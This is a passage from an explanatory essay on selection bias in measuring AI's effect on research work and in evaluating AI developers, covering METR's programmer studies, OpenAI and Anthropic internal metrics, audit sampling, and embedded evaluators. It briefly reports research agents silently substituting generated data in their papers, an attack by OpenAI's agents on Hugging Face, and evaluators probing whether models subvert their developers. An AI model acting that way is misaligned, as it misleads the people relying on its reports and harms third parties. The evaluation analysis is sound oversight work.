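Both systems also sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they generated, and did not always mention this in the finished paper. The experiments used systems from 2025 and one artificial task, so the exact rates may not apply to newer systems or to real research.

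The researchers also used a language model to look for these faults. It classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the finished papers, about what chance would give, and 74% when also given the systems' logs and code. Those records include choices and discarded experiments that a paper may omit.

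## Measures of AI's effect on real work when participants or developers supply the tasks

What researchers call uplift is how much more an employer's staff get done with a model than without it, which benchmark scores don't measure. To measure uplift on real work, researchers need tasks from people who do that work, and those people have their own preferences about which tasks to use AI for.

### Fifty-seven programmers and the tasks they kept back

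METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, has run two experiments on experienced open-source programmers. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. METR began the second, with newer tools, in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

The second experiment covered 57 programmers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first study, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects. The programmers chose tasks from their own projects and described each one to METR, which then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each task took.

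| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second experiment, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second experiment, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so they would not establish a speed-up even if the sample were perfect. METR thought the sample was seriously flawed and called the results an unreliable signal.

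Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted tasks but did not finish the ones randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one programmer finished none of those.

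The programmers who valued AI most were the most likely to decline to take part, and they were least likely to submit the tasks on which they expected it to save the most time. This could happen without anyone wanting to make AI look bad. One programmer from the first study, when asked to return, was torn between wanting to help and enjoying using AI.

### Why the missing tasks lower the estimate

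Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four.

| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100 | 77 | 23% |
| Seven (three high-gain tasks held back) | 70 | 62 | 11% |
| Six (all four held back) | 60 | 57 | 5% |

METR randomizes tasks only after the programmer has chosen which ones to submit. This makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, just as drawing lots among nurses made the training trials fair within each clinic, but it cannot measure AI's effect on tasks that were never submitted. Leaving those tasks out can even change the sign of the result. If AI made the six ordinary tasks 5% slower, an experiment on those six would find a slowdown, even though all ten tasks together would still take 17% less time with AI.

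Leaving tasks unfinished is a different problem because it happens after the draw and makes the two groups of tasks differ. Suppose half the tasks take four hours by hand and half take 12, and AI cuts the time for each by 20%. The average is 8 hours without AI and 6.4 with it. If a programmer gives up on three of every five long tasks when AI isn't allowed, the average for finished tasks without AI drops to 6.3 hours, and AI appears to save no time. An analyst can correct for this if the programmer predicted which tasks would be long, but not if the abandoned tasks turned out to be harder than expected. METR judged this problem less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

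METR paid $150 an hour in the first experiment and $50 in the second, which probably made the selection worse. A programmer who expects to lose a day by working without AI is less likely to agree to it for a third of the pay. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that pay also contributed, but both changed between the experiments, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

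METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the true effect for these programmers. That is likely, but the selection does not guarantee it, because the experiment also had measurement problems that could bias the estimates in either direction. The quality of some programmers' code, or the amount of documentation and tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. If they did less thorough work with AI, part of the time saved came from doing less. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, since they worked on something else while waiting.

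### How much could the missing tasks matter?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's released data to see whether AI saved more time for some tasks and programmers than for others. TFD put the overall time saving at 6%. Before random assignment, the programmers had estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. AI saved 12% on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimated saving for any one programmer was 25%.

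The programmers' expectations were therefore somewhat related to the actual savings, as METR's account of the bias requires. But the evidence is modest, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, preferring one that produced larger differences, and reported no margins of error.

The same analysis roughly corrects for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and half of the programmers are missing, that the saving on the missing tasks is about seven percentage points larger, and that the missing programmers resemble the one who gained most. The estimated saving then rises to about 20%. The author chose values that favoured a high answer and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

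Half is a large share of tasks to assume were withheld. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld. If 40% of programmers each withheld a quarter of their tasks, a tenth of all tasks would be missing. The table starts from the observed saving of 6% and assumes that withheld tasks would take as long without AI as submitted ones.

| Time AI saves on withheld tasks | 10% of tasks withheld | 30% of tasks withheld |
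|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7% | 8% |
| 50% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 14% | 31% |

The result would hardly change if AI saved 12% on the withheld tasks, as it did on the high-expectation tasks in the data, but would change a great deal if it saved 90%, as the programmer with the 20-hour tasks described. The submitted tasks don't show which figure is closer, and nobody can calculate useful bounds without a count of the withheld ones. METR says AI likely sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

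METR has proposed several other ways to study the question. It could pay more and run shorter, more intensive experiments, so that fewer people refuse to take part. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop programmers from withholding any, but the results would no longer describe the work they choose for themselves. If METR instead assigned each person to use AI for all tasks or none, participants would have less reason to withhold particular tasks. But even fewer AI enthusiasts would take part, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect.

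Other methods don't require anyone to give up AI. METR notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4% of the changes recorded on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Such records include people who would refuse an experiment, but they don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. Researchers can ask programmers to estimate that time in questionnaires, but METR has found that the answers are often inaccurate. METR also plans to keep testing what agents can do by themselves, which doesn't directly measure how much they help people.

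### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate

Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. A company's own records have an advantage over METR's experiment because nobody has to work without AI to produce them, but the company supplies both the tasks and the scores.

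OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often on researchers' tasks in July than in January, across several levels of difficulty. OpenAI measured difficulty by how long a person would need for the task, and an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded.

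Researchers decided which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI then left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Both steps can change the success rate. Suppose researchers have 1,000 tasks of similar length, and agents would succeed at half of them. The researchers delegate 400 that they think suit the agents. The classifier finds a clear outcome for 80% of successes, because the code runs and the researcher uses it, but for only 50% of failures, because researchers often close the session without comment.

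| Tasks counted | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, if agents had tried them | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The 400 that researchers delegated | 280 | 120 | 70% |
| Delegated tasks with a clear outcome | 224 | 60 | 79% |

The second filter could also lower the rate. If failures usually end in an obvious error, while the value of a success takes weeks to become clear, the classifier might label 80% of the failures and only half of the successes. The published rate would then be 59%. Readers could work out how much this matters if they knew how many outcomes were uncertain. In the table, 116 of the 400 delegated tasks are excluded, so the success rate on delegated tasks must lie between 56% and 85%. OpenAI says it excluded uncertain cases but doesn't say how many.

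OpenAI also removed points from its graph if they came from fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This is a sensible way to avoid noisy averages, and it doesn't depend directly on whether the agents succeeded. But researchers may rarely delegate some kinds of task because agents do them badly. The cutoff would then hide the weakest results until agents improved enough for more people to delegate those tasks.

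The first filter is not a problem if the company only wants to know how well agents do the work they currently receive, but the same figure would not reliably predict what would happen if researchers delegated everything.

What people choose to delegate also affects comparisons over time. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of clearly described tasks and 30% of vague ones. In January researchers delegate equal numbers of both, and the success rate is 55%. By July they have learned to write clearer instructions or to keep the vague tasks for themselves, so 80% of the delegated tasks are clear and the rate is 70%, although the agents are no better. Conversely, if researchers started with 80% clear tasks and moved to an even mixture as the agents improved by ten points on each kind, the rate would fall from 70% to 65%.

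OpenAI says that researchers are now delegating more complex work. Separating tasks by difficulty removes some of the bias this causes, but two six-hour tasks can still differ in how clearly they are defined. The published rise probably reflects real improvement, and could understate it, but it doesn't measure how much the agents would have improved on an unchanged set of tasks.

The definition of success is a measurement issue, separate from selection. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. That fits OpenAI's definition of an intern who works under direction, but the success rate would be a badly misleading measure of independent work.

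OpenAI also published totals, which depend less on anyone's choice of tasks. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher by usage spent more than $600 a day on agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures cover most of the company's agent use. They show that researchers rely heavily on agents, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. OpenAI warns that the work agents do least well will take up more of people's time and increasingly limit progress.

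### What counts as 26% of Anthropic's work

Eleven days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large pieces of the work under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

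Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its own July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them the most detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

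Such a sample includes only work that leaves a written record. A researcher who changes her mind about an experiment while walking home may leave no record, while an agent that posts regular updates leaves dozens. If AI-led work is 1.5 times as likely as other work to appear in the records, a measured share of 26% corresponds to a true share of about 19%. The bias could also run the other way, because people may stop mentioning a job once AI does it reliably. If AI-led work is only two-thirds as likely to appear, the true share is about 35%.

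The weights can matter even more. Imagine that a laboratory's records contain only three kinds of work, and that AI leads the first.

| Kind of work | Number of tasks | Hours per task by hand | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on training runs (AI leads) | 600 | 0.25 | 150 |
| Fixing faults in code | 300 | 2 | 600 |
| Designing experiments | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

AI leads 33% of the work if every category is weighted equally, 60% if every task is, and 9% if every hour is. All three figures are accurate, but they measure different things. Neither Raj's account nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains which kind of share the 26% is, so a reader who takes it to mean a quarter of the working day may be mistaken.

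If Anthropic rated the same list of July tasks for both February and July, the difference would reflect changes in how people did those tasks, just as a price index tracks a fixed basket of goods. But the list would include work that people took up only because AI had made it easy, and would leave out work they had dropped since February. Some of METR's programmers said they had changed the kinds of tasks they attempted in this way.

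### When Claude rates Claude's work

Using a Claude model as the judge can introduce a separate error. Suppose AI really leads 20% of the tasks in the sample and collaborates on another 72%. If the judge wrongly classifies one in 12 of the collaborative tasks as AI-led, the measured AI-led share rises six points to 26%. The share at AL3 or above stays at 92%, so the error would not show up there.

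As with the forged stock records at the clinics, a better sample would not correct this error, but outsiders could detect it by rating some of the same tasks themselves. To find work missing from the records, someone would have to watch randomly chosen staff at random times, or ask them what they were doing, and compare the findings with the records.

The low figure for February is some evidence that the judge has not always wrongly promoted work to AL4 at this rate. If half of the work was already collaborative then, the same rate would have put about 4% at AL4, but Anthropic reported less than 1%. The judge might still have started to wrongly promote more work as the agents' reports became longer and more confident, even if people were directing the work as closely as before.

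OpenAI's classifier raises the same concern because it rates both whether an agent succeeded and how long a person would have needed. If it labels a two-hour task as a six-hour one, the agent gets credit for a harder task than it completed. Using AI raters doesn't mean that either company's ratings are wrong. Human managers would also find it hard to rate 15,000 tasks consistently, and might be no more impartial about their own teams.

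### Staff estimates and an outside review

Companies also survey their own employees. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) examined a survey of staff about how they used the company's model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions, and framing, and because earlier studies had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

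METR examined Anthropic between August and October and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, in informal Slack polls and interviews, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

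According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because gains for individuals don't add up to the same gain for the company. The people who answered may also have been unusually keen on AI, and may have been thinking of the tasks they used it for most. Both figures can be roughly right. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole takes 54% as long, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

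METR's main evidence was a trend in benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of an index developed by Epoch AI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An estimate based only on released models would have used a sample that Anthropic chose, and in this case that sample made progress look slower.

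The benchmarks are also a selected sample. METR warned, according to Infobae, that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. The cuts did not bias METR's estimate, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it.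 But readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which depended on the data Anthropic gave it.

### Two research questions from outside the companies

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which no AI company chose the tasks. The research questions came from the researchers who wrote two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about how to detect when data have changed in a way that makes a model unreliable. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents could not look up the findings, and the researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

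For each question, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments, and internet access. The agent had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then graded the papers on a six-point scale, as they would a submission. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults in rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software fault, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. The researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests, and then added caveats to negative results instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their budget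 for model use unspent. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had many of the same difficulties when it tried the second question.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures because they concern different kinds of work. OpenAI's intern carries out well-defined tasks under direction, and a person supervises the work that Claude leads. An agent could do most of that work well and still fail to answer an open research question on its own. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on such questions.

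There were only two cases. An agent that could answer half of all such questions would have a one in four chance of failing two chosen at random, and an agent that could answer three-quarters would have a one in 16 chance. The researchers also did not choose the cases at random. They worked with authors who were willing to help, and one member of the core team was an author of the second paper. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Although the company had no influence over the tasks, the researchers acknowledged that these views could have influenced the study's design and interpretation.

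The grading may also be biased, because the authors knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the agent's. However, the agents had also asked an AI reviewer to judge their drafts, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It usually returned a "weak reject", which was milder than the human experts' verdict. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. This sample of AI judgements is small, but it gives some reason to check AI ratings of research against experts' ratings.

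Despite their limits, both cases include a complete count of attempts at the questions. Kirgis and colleagues contrast this with developers who submit AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review and may announce only the acceptances. The number of submissions is known for The AI Scientist v2. Three papers entered review at a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

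The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research. They were still seeking access to a version without those limits.

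## Assessment designs that take the choice away from the measured party

An assessor usually needs the measured party's permission to look at anything, but she rarely needs its help deciding where to look. If she chooses the sample herself, using rules she set beforehand, the party loses most of its influence over it.

### A sound sampling procedure

The inspector with 200 clinics should first write down what her pass rate will cover, such as every day next year on which any of the authority's sites treats patients. The authority cannot then say that its outreach posts, or clinics awaiting repairs, were never meant to count. It can still object to including them, but it will have to do so before anyone knows the results.

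Next she asks for a complete list of sites and opening days and checks it against a record that someone else keeps. Financial auditors have a duty to do this under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. When they rely on information from the client, they must obtain evidence, where necessary, that it is accurate and complete. The American standard, AS 1105, has a similar rule.

Accuracy and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. An auditor checks whether the sales in a company's ledger are real by picking entries and looking for their delivery notes. To find missing sales, she has to start with the warehouse's delivery notes and look for each one in the ledger, because checking ledger entries cannot reveal a sale that nobody entered.

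The inspector could do the same with delivery notes from the central drug store. If the authority's list omits ten of its 210 sites, and each note is equally likely to concern any site, 60 randomly chosen notes have a 95% chance of including at least one omitted site. The check can't detect an omitted post that buys its own drugs, so she might also use the payroll. Michigan accepted Flint's certificates for more than two decades before it compared the addresses with the city's pipe records. The logs of an AI developer's computing cluster could serve as the outside record for its list of attempts, because each run uses computing time whether or not it succeeds.

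She draws the sample only after that, by lot, from a list that neither side can still change, so the authority cannot nominate clinics. If she takes her random numbers from a public source, such as the next national lottery, the authority can also verify that she did not pick the clinics herself. She should draw the dates together with the clinics and keep them secret until she arrives, because the measured party can still prepare for a random schedule that is published in advance, as happened with the American air monitors.

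She also needs a rule for clinics that refuse or drop out. The auditing standard on sampling, ISA 530, allows a replacement when the test does not apply to the chosen item, such as a cheque that the company properly cancelled. If the test applies but the auditor cannot perform it or a suitable alternative, she must treat the item as an error.

When the authority struck four failing clinics from the inspector's random draw of 20, she visited neighbouring clinics instead and found a 75% pass rate. Under the auditors' rule, she would have counted the four as failures and reported 60%. That rule would be too harsh if the authority had good reasons and some of the four were well run, so she could also report the highest possible rate, 80%, which counts all four as passes. Either way, the authority gains nothing by keeping her away from a bad clinic. She can replace sites that turn out to have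 closed for good from a reserve list drawn at the same time as the sample.

Finally, she publishes the attempt list, which gives every clinic drawn, the result of each visit, and the reason for every refusal or replacement. Readers can then see if she or the authority has dropped an awkward result.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

These steps assume that the assessor wants an accurate answer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years.

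The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to the new system. There, they also assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated the auditors' measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

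Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where an invented figure would please the client and still look plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most. This is a stronger result than better reporting alone, since it suggests that plants had polluted partly because they could count on a lenient audit.

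The experiment changed who chose the auditor but not how the sample was chosen. It mainly corrected false reporting, so it does not show what random selection of chimneys or days would achieve. The researchers also introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But an assessor who depends on the measured party for her next contract has reason to accept whatever list it offers, and the results suggest that this dependence can matter a great deal.

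### Test tasks that the developer cannot predict

An AI developer can rebuild its product around the test, which a clinic authority would find difficult. Drawing tasks fairly from a published list gives the developer no say in the sample, but the developer can still train for that list and neglect everything else. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether an evaluator can discourage this by hiding which tasks it will use.

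In the model, society cares about a large set of tasks, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of them. The developer may know about others, perhaps because it has private tests, but it does not know which tasks the evaluator knows. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer then trains its model to maximize the expected score, and the test takes place.

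Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator holds four of them. The developer has ten units of training effort, and its score on each task is 50 times the square root of the effort it puts into that task.

| How the developer spends its effort | Score on each of the evaluator's four tasks | Score on each of the other six | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the evaluator's four | 79 | 0 | 32 |
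| Evenly on all ten | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the evaluator publishes its four tasks, the developer's best strategy is to train only for those, which gives a score of 79. If the evaluator says only that it will pick one task at random from a secret list, and the developer thinks any of the ten tasks could come up, training for only four has an expected score of 32 and training for all ten has an expected score of 50. The developer therefore trains for all ten, including six that the evaluator has never heard of.

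The evaluator gains this by hiding its ignorance. If the developer knew that only four tasks could ever appear, a random draw from those four would give it no reason to train for the rest. Truong and colleagues express the condition as a limit on society's loss compared with the best model the developer could have built:

loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ is each task's share of the total importance to society, and π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to be the one tested. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of the weight that would have to move between tasks to make μ and π equal. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is useful only if TV is less than a quarter. A developer that knew all the tasks and thought the evaluator would test them in proportion to their importance would build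 the best model for society.

A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator would want to use more. But each task it reveals teaches the developer something about the secret list. In the model, the upper limit on the loss after t rounds with k tasks each is:

loss ≤ 4B × kt ÷ (kt + number of tasks that matter)

With 400 tasks, this guarantee becomes useless after about 133 tasks have been revealed. That takes 33 rounds at four tasks per round, but just over four rounds at 32 tasks per round. The actual loss may be much smaller.

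The evaluator can counter the leak by looking for tasks it has overlooked, for example in user complaints, and adding them to its list. The faster it does this, the more it can safely reveal. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number of tasks per round. The result is between three and four if there are 400 tasks, scores vary as much as pass-or-fail results can, and a tenth of the evaluator's weight moves to newly found gaps each round. The resulting score would have a standard error of about 27 percentage points, too large to rank similar models. The formula gives equal weight to the variance of the score and the loss from narrow training, but a buyer choosing between two models would probably care more about the variance.

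The researchers also ran simulations with 400 tasks based on results from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used four of them. A developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to train on came close to the best possible result under random testing, but stayed well below it with a fixed public test, however many tasks the evaluator published. The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the simulations test the mathematics more than they show how real companies behave.

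Real companies may guess the evaluator's list better than the model allows, or find it too expensive to retrain for every hint. They can also see the tasks directly. When an evaluator tests an AI model on the developer's own servers, the questions pass through the developer's systems, and secrecy depends on an agreement not to read or keep them. A small set of reserved tasks, like FrontierMath's held-out problems, can reveal some misuse afterwards, but only if those tasks have stayed secret.

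### Naming the evidence in advance

A developer can run a fair test and still decide afterwards which results count. In tests for dangerous abilities, the developer has an incentive to favour low scores, because a model with little knowledge of biological weapons is easier to release.

Suppose a company compares its model with human experts on six tests with independent results. The model is exactly as good as the experts, so each test has about a 50% chance of showing it below their level. There is a 98% chance that at least one test will do so, and the company can present that one as reassuring. If the company had named a single test beforehand, the chance would have been 50%.

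Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked for this kind of advance commitment in the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, which they had helped to write. None of the reports stated concretely what combination of results would have led the company to a different conclusion about the model's risk. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had an internal practice of setting "indicative thresholds", but readers could not tell how the companies would have weighed mixed results.

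The o3 report shows how much a choice of method can matter. On a test about faults in virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that made the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asked for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. SecureBio published its advice on method after the report came out, so OpenAI had no recommendation to follow at the time. If OpenAI had stated in advance which version it would use and what score would be worrying, readers would at least have known that it did not choose the version after seeing the results.

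Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish an indicative list of results that would signal substantially more risk than the developers expect. They would not make the list binding, because the science is young and a company may have good reasons to reinterpret a test. Even a non-binding list lets anyone see when the company departs from it and judge its explanation. Naming results in advance does not help if the company chooses easy tests or tries the model privately before publishing the list. The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, all published before the checklist. The researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

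### When a company can leave without anyone knowing

All these designs assume that the measured party agrees to take part and stays until the end. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published by METR in May 2026, sets out the terms on which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

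However, each company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have announced the withdrawal. METR wrote each company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could have read its own assessment and then withdrawn.

Suppose eight companies begin such a process, and four would get a good report and four a bad one. Three of the four with bad reports leave after reading them, so the public sees five assessments, 80% of them good. Readers who knew that eight had started could work out that the true share of good reports was between 50% and 88%. If companies can leave silently, readers don't know how many reports are missing and might assume the five are the whole group.

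Readers can't assume the worst about an absent company, because they can't tell whether it left or METR never invited it. Ronald Dye raised a similar objection to unravelling.

The four named companies all stayed, and METR's terms do not imply that any other company left. But the option to leave can influence how the companies that stay are assessed. METR says it depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

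METR stands by its conclusions and says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. A simple improvement would be to publish the list of participants on the first day. Some companies would then decline, but they would have to do so before seeing their results. If one company with a good record and two with bad ones declined, the published share of good reports would be 60% instead of 80%, closer to the true 50%. If the names are too sensitive, METR could publish only the number of companies that started, which would let readers calculate bounds.

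### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators had usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage misses risks from models a company already uses internally, and that it could not have caught the problem behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator who sees only the final version has a sampling frame that leaves out earlier ones. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had an interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, and it later did.

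By the end of November, both companies had started, on different terms.

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams see them | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
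| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the models, approves staff contacts in advance and can request redactions of confidential material |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | OpenAI and METR agree the run, the access and the resources. METR then sets its own priorities |

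In every row, the company chose which evaluator to invite. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says experts see this as a threat to independence. It also says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

METR's agreement with Anthropic leaves the most choice to the evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may share information with the six METR researchers as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, except in the excluded categories. METR can publish without permission and can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers can therefore learn that something is missing, which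 they could not always learn from METR's earlier pilot.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place their own examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports giving evaluators inside access, but a bank does not pick its examiners. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic concedes the parallel is imperfect.

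OpenAI's programme started on 16 November and is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months. The team can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

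If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The arrangement has the same weakness as a factory audit in which managers choose which workers are interviewed. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

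The agreement between OpenAI and METR divides the choice more evenly. "The largest run" is a clear rule that leaves OpenAI little room to pick a flattering run, and METR can sample model versions and records of the model's behaviour within it. But the findings may not hold for smaller runs, which OpenAI's own safety staff could give less attention. OpenAI's other two evaluators have different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but outsiders learn less from an evaluation written mainly for the company.

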